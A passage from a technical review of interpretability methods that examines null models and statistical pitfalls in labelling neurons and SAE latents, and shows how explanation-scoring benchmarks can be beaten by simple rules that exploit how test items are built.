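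A threshold of 0.04 is low. When the mask and the concept cover equally many pixels, they need to share only 7.7% of those pixels to meet it. More than 90% of a "lamp" unit's strongest activations could therefore fall on something other than lamps. The threshold is still far above what random placement would give, since a mask that covers a random 0.5% of the pixels has an expected overlap of at most about 0.005 with any concept. But random placement is a weak null, because real activations aren't scattered at random and the program picks the best of 1,197 concepts.

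Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people had found interpretable, so they don't show how well the method labels the rest.

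The number of labelled units depends on the threshold, as the number of retrieval heads does. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold did not change how networks ranked by number of labels, so their comparisons between networks are more trustworthy than any single count.

### Rotating the axes

Some earlier work had found that individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, a unit's concept label would reflect what the whole layer represents rather than anything particular to that unit. Bau and colleagues tested this with a null model that keeps all the information in a layer but changes its axes.

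Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars, so that they form the two axes of a plane. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the first new axis responds equally to dogs and cars, and neither label fits it well. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could reverse it and produce exactly the same outputs. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all of them.

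The rotated layer yielded labels for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. The original units are therefore special directions, at least for this list of concepts, and searching a long list doesn't fully explain their labels.

The test can't show whether the layer represents a concept, because the rotated layer contains the same information. It also can't show that the network uses a unit as its label suggests. The remaining 20% is not an estimate of the share of false labels, because a random direction's overlap with "sky" is real even though training didn't single out that direction.

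Another of their experiments supports the distinction between what a layer can do and how easy its units are to label. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, left the network's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5%, against about 50%) but considerably reduced the number of concepts found. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

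A rotation null can also preserve more of the original network. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measures how many neurons specialise in a single cluster, using networks with 4,096 neurons trained on synthetic data with known clusters. A neuron could appear specialised because most of its weight falls on one block of inputs, so the study's null keeps the amount of weight in each block and randomises only its direction. The trained networks had far more specialised neurons than the null. With 5,000 randomisations per network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, so the test avoids the problem of too few random draws. These results do not show whether the same holds for networks trained on ordinary text or images.

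### Regrouping the dimensions of a head

A similar null exists for attention heads. Each head handles a fixed block of a layer's dimensions, and a researcher can shuffle the dimensions into random groups of the same size. If heads are meaningful units, they should look more specialised than the random groups.

Without such a null, even clear roles are hard to interpret. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, some heads attend mostly to objects and others mostly to the background. It compares these heads with those of a model that can attend only within small windows of the image, where the heads look much alike. This shows that the pattern depends on the architecture, but not that heads are more specialised than random groups of dimensions would be.

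### Why rare concepts need the right measure

If a concept appears in 1% of images, a neuron that never fires matches the concept's presence or absence in 99% of them. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a label fits, because nearly all of the matches come from images where the concept is absent and the neuron does not fire.

Accuracy also does a poor job of distinguishing a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a dog, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. A label that is too narrow covers only 50 of them, and one that is too broad covers all 100 plus 100 unrelated images. The table shows how several measures would score these two labels and the correct label, "dog".

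| Measure | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Recall: share of active images that fit the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision: share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Inverse AUC | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

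Inverse AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image that fits the label than on a random image that doesn't. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Only the last three measures clearly penalise both mistakes.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two sanity checks on neurons with a known or best-fitting concept. One check removed half of the concept's labels at random, and the other doubled the number of labels by adding random inputs. A measure passed if its score fell by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons from image and language models as well as on simulated ones.

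Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Accuracy failed both checks. When half the labels were missing, it fell for only 24% of real neurons. Recall never fell when the labels were too broad. Researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's most active images and ask whether a description fits, so a neuron that responds only to dogs would get a perfect score for "animal".

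Most failures came from rare concepts. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall changed clearly with the extra labels. At lower rates, several measures barely changed. This is a particular problem for SAE latents, which are rarely active.

A good measure can also fail when the inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passed the check for broad labels on a uniform sample but failed it when half of the sample came from the neuron's most active inputs. Bills and colleagues used this kind of sample to score GPT-4's descriptions, which helps explain why a later audit found low precision among high-scoring descriptions.

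Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum requirement. Their second experiment tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Intersection over union, which had passed the checks, scored 0.81, and precision, which had failed one of them, scored 0.80. Passing the checks therefore doesn't guarantee much of an advantage in choosing labels.

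Even correlation needs accurate concept labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time when they judged whether an image showed a concept. In the example of the 10,000 images, a single rater would correctly mark 87 dogs and wrongly mark 1,287 other images. The correlation for a perfect dog neuron would drop from 1 to 0.21. A majority vote of three independent raters would still leave more than four wrong marks for every correct one. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the 384 heads. The study addresses this by combining the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image is to show the concept.

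### A significance test for a concept label

A label with a low overlap score, such as one just above Network Dissection's threshold, might be a random match. To address this, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a labelling method that attaches a p-value to each label. INVERT uses the inverse AUC from the table above, which is 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the concept. It converts this score into a p-value with the Mann-Whitney test, a standard way to check whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

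Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The candidate labels were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 images each, and 473 broader categories. INVERT can also join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". It picks the label with the highest AUC. They treat p-values below 0.05 as significant.

The p-value is calculated for a single comparison, but the label is chosen as the best of at least 1,473. If a neuron's activations were unrelated to all of the classes, around 25 of the 1,000 classes would still exceed an AUC of about 0.58 by chance, which is enough for p < 0.05 with 50 images in a class. The best of them would typically have an AUC of about 0.63 and a p-value near 0.001. Nearly every such neuron would therefore get a "significant" label, so the null rate of the test is close to 100%. The main text describes no correction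 for searching over many candidate labels.

A Bonferroni correction for 1,473 concepts would raise the required AUC to about 0.67 for a single class. The labels that Bykov and colleagues show would easily pass, and chance is an implausible explanation for them even without the test. For one neuron in ResNet18, another image classifier, the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96. Even a much broader label for the same neuron has an AUC of 0.82, which is about 30 standard errors above 0.5.

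A statistically significant label can still be wrong because the right concept isn't on the list of candidates. INVERT gave another ResNet18 neuron the label "African chameleon", which was significant. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the neuron's activations are unrelated to chameleons had not ruled out any other explanation for them.

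INVERT also tends to choose narrow labels, as one would expect from the sanity checks on inverse AUC. Without restrictions, labels made of a single class usually score highest. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover, and raising this minimum gives the truck neuron broader labels with lower scores. The label depends on this setting, and the right setting cannot be determined from a p-value.

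Despite these problems, INVERT often finds the correct concept. Bykov and colleagues tested it on the output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct label is known, and it found that label for between 73% and 87% of them. Network Dissection found it for about 19%, though its masks were rough ones made from the rectangles around objects.

### How LAPE finds language-specific neurons

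Researchers have labelled neurons in language models by the language each neuron responds to. A widely used method, *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE), examines the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied it to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*.

LAPE first measures how often each neuron is active, meaning above zero, on text in each language. It divides these rates by their sum so that they add up to 1, and then calculates the entropy of the result:

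entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is a language's part of the total. The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. The following table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Chinese | English | French | Hindi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0.71 |
| B | 30% | 28% | 32% | 30% | 1.39 |
| C | 0.40% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.71 |

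Neuron A's rates add up to 50%, so its values of *p* are 0.80, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. Neuron B's entropy is close to the maximum for four languages, which is ln 4, or 1.39. Neuron C has the same entropy as A although it is hardly ever active, so LAPE discards neurons that don't have a high activation rate in any language. Gurgurov and colleagues set this limit at the 95th percentile. From the remaining neurons, they keep those with the lowest entropy, up to a chosen share of 1% to 5%. They label each one with every language in which its activation rate is above the 95th percentile.

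Selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy yields 1% of neurons in any network. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LAPE finds 4,587 language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which is 1% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, rounded down. If someone shuffled the texts' language tags, every neuron would be about equally active in each "language" and all the entropies would be close to the maximum, but the same rule would still select 4,587 neurons. The count is therefore no evidence that language-specific neurons exist, just as selecting the top 2% of heads can't show how many induction heads a model has.

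*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to SAE latents using fixed cutoffs, which let the count vary. A latent had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its activation rate in every other language had to be below half its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million latents (0.03%) met these conditions. This count could have been zero, so it is informative in a way that LAPE's count is not, though it still depends on the cutoffs.

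Shuffling the language tags would give a natural null model for such a count, but it would be easy to reject, because with 100,000 tokens per language even tiny differences in activation would be detectable. A neuron could also depart from this null because it responds to an alphabet or to the topics that texts in one language happen to cover. For a stricter null, one could compare several collections of text in the same language and measure how low the entropy gets.

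A percentile cut doesn't determine how much the sets of neurons selected for two languages overlap. Gurgurov and colleagues found that 290 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were labelled both Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of the neurons for either language. If the two sets were random draws from 4,587 neurons, they would share about 32. The overlap is therefore evidence of something the two languages share, perhaps vocabulary or spelling.

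### The audit of 17 models

The main evidence for language-specific neurons comes from ablation. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used it to test for Chinese-specific and English-specific neurons in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's prediction error. They chose neurons using 32 sentences per language, set those neurons to zero, and measured the increase in error on 12 other sentences per language.

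Removing the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons damaged English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Each set therefore mainly affected its own language in five of the 17 models.

The following table shows, for four models, how much more the error increased on the targeted language than on the other language.

| Model | Chinese neurons removed | English neurons removed | Sum |
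|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 |

The sum was significantly above zero in all 17 models. The English value was negative in seven of them, although none of the negative values was statistically distinguishable from zero. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that removal hurts the targeted language more in every case is therefore too strong.

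The sum also accounts for the possibility that damage impairs these models' performance more in Chinese than in English, whichever neurons are damaged. That would increase the first number and reduce the second by the same amount, so the sum would not change. A positive sum is therefore evidence of some language-specific structure even in models that fail the two-way test. Greater fragility in Chinese could also explain why the English half of the test fails so often, though Wu and colleagues don't test this.

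The pattern also depends on how Wu and colleagues rank the neurons. In nine models, they repeated the selection using only the difference in activation between the two languages, without the gradient. The Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine. This ranking shows no difference between the languages, whereas the first suggests that only Chinese has reliable neurons of its own. The two rankings select different neurons because a neuron can be very active on English text and still have little effect on the output. LAPE also relies on activation alone.

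With only 12 test sentences per language, the individual estimates are imprecise. The result for Chinese is still hard to dismiss because it appears in every model and is often very large. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Chinese neurons increased the average error per token by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. An average increase of 10.7 means that the model gave the correct tokens about 44,000 times less probability.

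"Chinese" may also be too narrow a label for these neurons, since Wu and colleagues compared only two languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared seven and found that most neurons associated with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B are shared with other languages, usually Japanese. Removing the neurons shared by only Chinese and Japanese made the model worse at both. In a comparison between Chinese and English alone, a neuron for Chinese and Japanese would look like a Chinese neuron.

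The audit found similar problems with other labels. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, the top neurons all responded steadily more or steadily less as numbers grew. Neurons that prefer numbers in the middle of the range can't have a high linear correlation, so this ranking missed them, but a ranking that allowed for curves found them in every model. In a test of neurons selective for single concepts, the gap between the target concept and others fell from about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose the neurons to about 2 on new data. Several concepts did worse than made-up concepts.

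### What ablation adds to the count

Defenders of LAPE can reply that the percentile cut was never meant as evidence. It selects candidates, and later experiments test whether they matter. This is a good reply, because selecting 1% of neurons at random would produce the same count, but there would be no reason to expect the resulting "Chinese" neurons to affect Chinese more than other languages.

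Changing the neurons' activity can also change the language a model uses. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the language of the question and increased the activity of those for another language. The model answered in the intended language 42% of the time when they used the top 1% of neurons and 55% of the time when they used the top 5%. Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing a language's latents made their model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages.

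But these experiments test a set of neurons as a whole. A set could have a large effect even if most of its members did nothing, so ablation can support the claim that Chinese neurons exist without supporting the count of 681 that Gurgurov and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B. The rise from 42% to 55% also suggests that the cut at 1% isn't a natural boundary, since the neurons just beyond it evidently help to control the language too.

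Ablation can also contradict a label. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons that LAPE labelled as English did no measurable damage. The study's own method compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values, which LAPE treats as inactive. Removing the English neurons this method selected did substantial damage, so the model seems to have English-specific neurons, but LAPE labelled the wrong ones. Across all seven languages, removing the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as removing LAPE's, which suggests that many of LAPE's neurons contribute little.

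The new method also uses a percentile cut, so the number of neurons it selects isn't evidence either. But when the study varied the cut, the damage became less specific to the target language as more neurons were included. A curve like this shows how quickly the labels lose their meaning further down the ranking, provided that random sets of neurons of the same size don't produce the same effect.

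## Explanation scores that can be earned without the explanation

A language model that writes its own labels doesn't choose from a fixed list of concepts, so the main evidence for each label is its explanation score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simple rules could score well on the same test items without using the description or the text. They could on several public sets of items, and some rules did better than language models that were given both.

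### Building a fuzzing item

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced detection and fuzzing in 2024 as cheaper alternatives to simulation. The group put the cost at $125 per million latents with GPT-4o mini as the scorer, compared with $4,700 for simulation. The original fuzzing test used 70 texts on which the latent was active. The active tokens were marked in 50 of them, and a similar number of inactive tokens were marked in the other 20. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed to notice when the marks were in the wrong place.

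Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents, uses a later version of the test. Chen examined its stored runs for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. In a typical run, a scorer judges 25 items for one latent: 20 texts on which the latent is active (positives) and five on which it isn't (negatives). Each positive is a 17-token window centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token. The program then places the marks:

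1. In each positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that window.
2. It counts the active tokens in each positive, including weakly active ones, and rounds the average up to a whole number.
3. It marks that many tokens in each negative. The positions are random, but the program resets the random seed each time, so all negatives in a run have marks in the same places.

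Suppose every positive has five active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Only the first two reach 30% of the maximum, so each positive gets two marks and each negative gets five. In the stored runs, negatives average 3.6 marks and positives 1.9.

The scorer sees five items at a time. Because positives outnumber negatives four to one, a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time. Chen therefore uses *balanced accuracy*:

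balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected).

Always answering "yes" gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Counting marks instead of reading

Chen calls a rule *explanation-free* if it uses only how an item was built, that is, the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which text each token belongs to. The simplest such rule answers "no" if an item has as many marks as the program gives to negatives, and "yes" otherwise. It rejects every negative and also the 6% of positives with that many marks, so its balanced accuracy is about (94% + 100%)/2, or 97%.

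This rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the number of marks in the negatives, which Chen supplies. Two other rules don't use that number. One outputs "yes" if an item has fewer marks than the item with the most marks in the run. The other outputs "yes" if the marks form one unbroken span. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy.

| Method | GPT-2 small, first 500 latents | GPT-2 small, another 500 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents |
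|---|---|---|---|
| Language model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Mark count, told the negatives' number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

Chen found the last two rules after looking at the first 500 latents, so their scores on those latents could have been too optimistic. Chen then held the rules fixed and tested them on another 500 latents, where they still beat the scorers. The result for Gemma is unresolved, with only 27 runs and a 95% interval of −0.134 to 0.171 for the second rule's lead over the scorers.

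The maximum rule uses more information than a scorer does, because it needs the marks of all 25 items, while a scorer sees five at a time. The span rule needs only the item being scored, so it is the fairest comparison, and it does worse than the scorers on Gemma.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Chen then ran the scoring software that Neuronpedia's current code specifies, and it produced the same marks as the reconstruction for all 50,699 items and the same item order as every stored run. The reconstruction is therefore unlikely to be wrong, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the software produced the stored runs.

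A rule that answers "yes" if the ninth of the 17 tokens, the centre one, has a mark scores 0.979, even better than counting. But this score depends on the random seed, which happens to leave the centre unmarked in nearly all negatives. If the program drew new positions for every negative, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre about 21% of the time, and the rule's score would fall to 0.880.

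Chen also proves that no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above ½(1 + *D*), where *D* is the total variation distance between the marks on positives and those on negatives. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between the probability that a positive's marks fall in the set and the probability that a negative's marks do. If both groups have the same distribution of marks, *D* is zero and every such rule scores 0.5 on average.

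EleutherAI's current software, delphi, has the same problem as Neuronpedia. It uses windows of 32 tokens and always marks the 25th token of a negative. Chen rebuilt delphi's items and found that only 4.3% of positives have a mark on that token, so a rule that checks only whether it is marked scores 0.978. Detection doesn't have this weakness because its items have no marks.

### Position and sequence cues in simulation

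A simulation score is a single correlation between predicted and actual activations, computed over the tokens of all texts. If each text is a window centred on the component's peak activation, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others can give a high score without using the explanation.

Suppose a latent is equally active on the middle token of 20 windows and inactive everywhere else, including in five other windows. The centre rule is wrong about only five of the 425 tokens, and its correlation is 0.89. Real latents fit this pattern less closely, but 91% of Neuronpedia's activating examples for the 500 latents peak on the middle token, and the centre rule has an average correlation of 0.732. Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores for comparison, but Chen ran simulations on the examples for 49 latents. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.386, about half the centre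 rule's score on the same examples.

For OpenAI's neuron data, Bills and colleagues usually scored each description on five texts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A scorer can therefore get some credit for predicting which texts have high activations, even if it can't tell which tokens do. To measure how much, Chen used an oracle that predicts a text's true average activation for every token in that text. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the oracle's average correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

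The oracle uses the true activations, so it isn't an explanation-free rule. But OpenAI's files list the five strongly activating texts first, and a rule that predicts 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest scores 0.227 without using an explanation. GPT-4 can't have used this order, because it didn't see it.

The comparison with the oracle also makes GPT-4 look worse than it is. Chen splits the correlation *r* into two terms:

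*r* = *r*<sub>w</sub>√(1 − *η*²)√(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*<sub>b</sub>*ηη̂*.

Here *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between the texts' true and predicted averages. The oracle's score is *η*, and *η̂* measures how much the predictions vary between texts rather than within them. For GPT-4, the averages are *r*<sub>w</sub> = 0.143, *r*<sub>b</sub> = 0.270 and *η̂* = 0.296. Putting these into the formula gives about 0.13 for the first term and 0.02 for the second. Most of GPT-4's low score therefore seems to come from predicting the right tokens within each text, which the oracle cannot do.

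A description such as "legal language" should get some credit for predicting the right texts if the neuron is active mostly in legal texts. Chen recommends reporting the within-text part of the score separately, since the total doesn't show how much came from predicting the right texts and how much from predicting activity within them.

### Do scorers use the cues?

The rules show that a scorer could succeed without the description, but not that any scorer does. Chen checked the stored GPT-2 runs for signs that scorers were doing this. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other positives for the same latent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points and could have been zero. Neither model was less likely to accept positives that had as many marks as the negatives. Texts with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge, which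 could explain the Gemini result.

In a more direct test, Chen removed the cue by giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive, which reduced the count and centre rules to chance (0.499 and 0.494). Llama 3.1 70B, run again on both versions, scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by 0.001 with the new ones. Gemma 3 27B, which Chen used because Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved by 0.028. If the original marks had inflated these scores, both models should have done worse with the new ones. The evidence for Llama is good, but Gemma's result is less reliable because a quarter of its responses were in the wrong format.

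The position cue also had little effect on Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Chen cut the same passages four ways and had Jev simulate the activations of 43 latents.

| Window | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Peak at a random position | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Using shorter windows raised the score by 0.08, but centring the peak did not raise it. Scores from pipelines with different window lengths are therefore not comparable, even if no scorer uses the position of the peak.

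However, a model can learn to exploit the examples. Chen trained a small text model on Neuronpedia's examples to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 when trained with the descriptions and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. Some of the score without descriptions may reflect legitimate general knowledge about which tokens tend to activate latents. But when Chen tested the model trained with descriptions on windows without the position cue, its score fell to 0.193.

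### Published rankings

Misleading scores would do less harm if they still ranked latents and dictionaries correctly. Chen tested this on one published comparison. Paulo and colleagues had reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for one of 16,000. Removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. However, Llama 3.1 70B gave the smaller dictionary a slightly higher score both with and without the cues, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The cues therefore had little effect on this gap, but the test doesn't confirm the published order.

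Chen also compared how Jev ranked 49 latents on Neuronpedia's examples and on windows without the position cue. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the scores on Neuronpedia's examples had a correlation of 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, these results don't show that the cue distorts the ranking.

It doesn't rule out distortion either. Chen tested whether the criterion could detect a problem by planting a position cue in the examples for half of the latents. The criterion detected nothing in 200 attempts, but the cue had raised Jev's scores without changing the ranking much, so there was little distortion to detect. How well the criterion would work on a distorted ranking is unknown.

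### A standard for explanation scores

Chen proposes to count a score as evidence for a description only if

score with the real description > *S* and score with a shuffled description ≤ *S*,

where *S* is the best score that any explanation-free rule achieves on the same items. A shuffled description is one that the explainer wrote for a different component. It resembles the real one in style and length but should have nothing to do with the component.

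Both conditions are needed because a scorer can meet one and fail the other. A scorer could beat every rule by guessing from the text, for example by always picking unusual words, but the shuffled control would reveal this because the scorer would do equally well with a shuffled description. A scorer could also do better with the real description than with a shuffled one and still do worse than a rule that counts marks. In that case the description helps, but the level of the score doesn't show that the description is good.

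This second situation does occur. On detection items for 50 latents, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with real descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so it clearly uses the descriptions. On fuzzing items for the same latents, it scored 0.797, well below the centre rule's 0.985, so it fails the standard there. A failure can therefore reflect badly built items rather than bad descriptions. The gap between scores with real and shuffled descriptions is more informative about the descriptions themselves.

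The standard also depends on which rules a researcher thinks of. A longer search could find a better rule and raise *S*, so Chen wants researchers to specify the rules in advance.

OpenAI's original work included a different kind of baseline, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as a lookup table. It predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone, using the neuron's average activation on that token. This tests whether a description captures anything beyond the token's identity. The table isn't an explanation-free rule like Chen's, because it reads the text. Chen's rules test whether the items require any reading at all, and a description could pass either test while failing the other.

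### Windows without the position cue

To test whether any scorer can meet the standard, Chen built new items for 49 of the GPT-2 latents from ordinary web text. Each latent usually had ten 64-token windows. Five contained a token that activated the latent, placed at a random position in the window, and the other five were chosen at random. On these items, the centre rule's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.003.

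On these windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real description scored higher for 46 of the 49 latents. Within-text predictions accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331, so Jev was mostly identifying the right tokens. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Both models therefore use the descriptions, but their margin over the strongest baselines is less certain. Half of the windows are still random, so an oracle that knows each window's average activation scores 0.166. Jev beat that oracle on 34 latents (p = 0.0094), but the result is not significant after correction for the paper's 19 main tests. A second oracle, which picks the best fixed position for each latent, scores 0.171. Jev beat it clearly, but Llama did not. Neither oracle is a realistic competitor, since both use the true activations.

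Anyone who builds such windows also has to add the special start token before the text. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's own examples, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.082 without the start token and 0.978 with it. In GPT-2, whatever token comes first has an internal vector about 29 times the typical length, and in the median case 84% of the SAE's total activation was on that token.

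### False positives that random texts miss

Even a careful scorer can give a bad description a high score if the test items never reveal its mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and is described as "years 2000 and 2001". One of the two years is wrong, but OpenAI's score can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%, so the description would get a perfect score almost every time.

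The audit instead had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each description and checked whether the neuron was active on them. It also collected texts on which the neuron was active and checked whether they fit the description. For 300 neurons with original scores of at least 0.8, precision was 0.64 and recall was only 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the texts on which the neurons were active. The original scores didn't identify the better descriptions within this group (correlation −0.1), though the narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation.

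As a null model, the audit paired each description with random neurons from a layer. It also tested groups of neurons by fitting a probe, a weighted sum of their activations that predicts whether a text fits the description. The table gives the average F1 score.

| Neurons | With matching descriptions | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
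| 2, with a probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The highest score, 0.73 for 16 neurons, is the weakest evidence for the descriptions, because 16 random neurons do almost as well. A probe can extract information about many concepts from almost any large group of neurons. Single neurons have the lowest score but by far the clearest advantage over chance.

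Small samples let even more false positives through. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) kept a latent's description if a language model achieved an F1 score above 0.9 on five texts that activated the latent and five that didn't. A description passes only if the model gets all ten right (F1 of 1.00) or its only error is one false positive (0.91). Guessing would pass only 0.6% of the time, but a description that fits every activating text and one in five of all other texts would pass 74% of the time.

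Such a description would be nearly useless for predicting when the latent is active. This SAE has exactly one active latent per text, and only 211 latents were ever active during training, so the average latent is active on about 0.5% of texts. The description would be wrong about 98% of the texts it fits. A larger sample of negatives is most needed for broad labels like "Human Behavior and Decision-Making", which passed with 0.91.

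Harder negatives also help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 random texts that don't activate the latent, and up to 50 that don't activate it but do activate a latent with a similar direction. If a latent labeled "legal language" responds only to warranties, random texts will rarely expose the mistake, but texts that activate other legal latents probably will.

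### High scores without causal effects

All of these tests compare a description with a component's activity. OpenAI notes that a neuron active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. The same description would predict the activity equally well in both cases.

Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on the neuron's effects. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. As Atkinson and Feucht give it,

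ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

The ablation score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than a constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead. The ablation score still doesn't test what the neuron is for, since an accurate simulation would score well whichever account of the full stops is right.

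The 2023 audit tested a stronger claim by copying activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. The audit did this for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept.

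Neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by their activations had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the layer does contain neurons with causal effects, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. However, the audit found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer, so a single neuron may be too small a unit for this kind of test.

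### Settings that change the scores

Explanation scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the component. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

intraclass correlation = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents).

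They treat values below 0.5 as poor. The following results are for Pythia 160M.

| What changes between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
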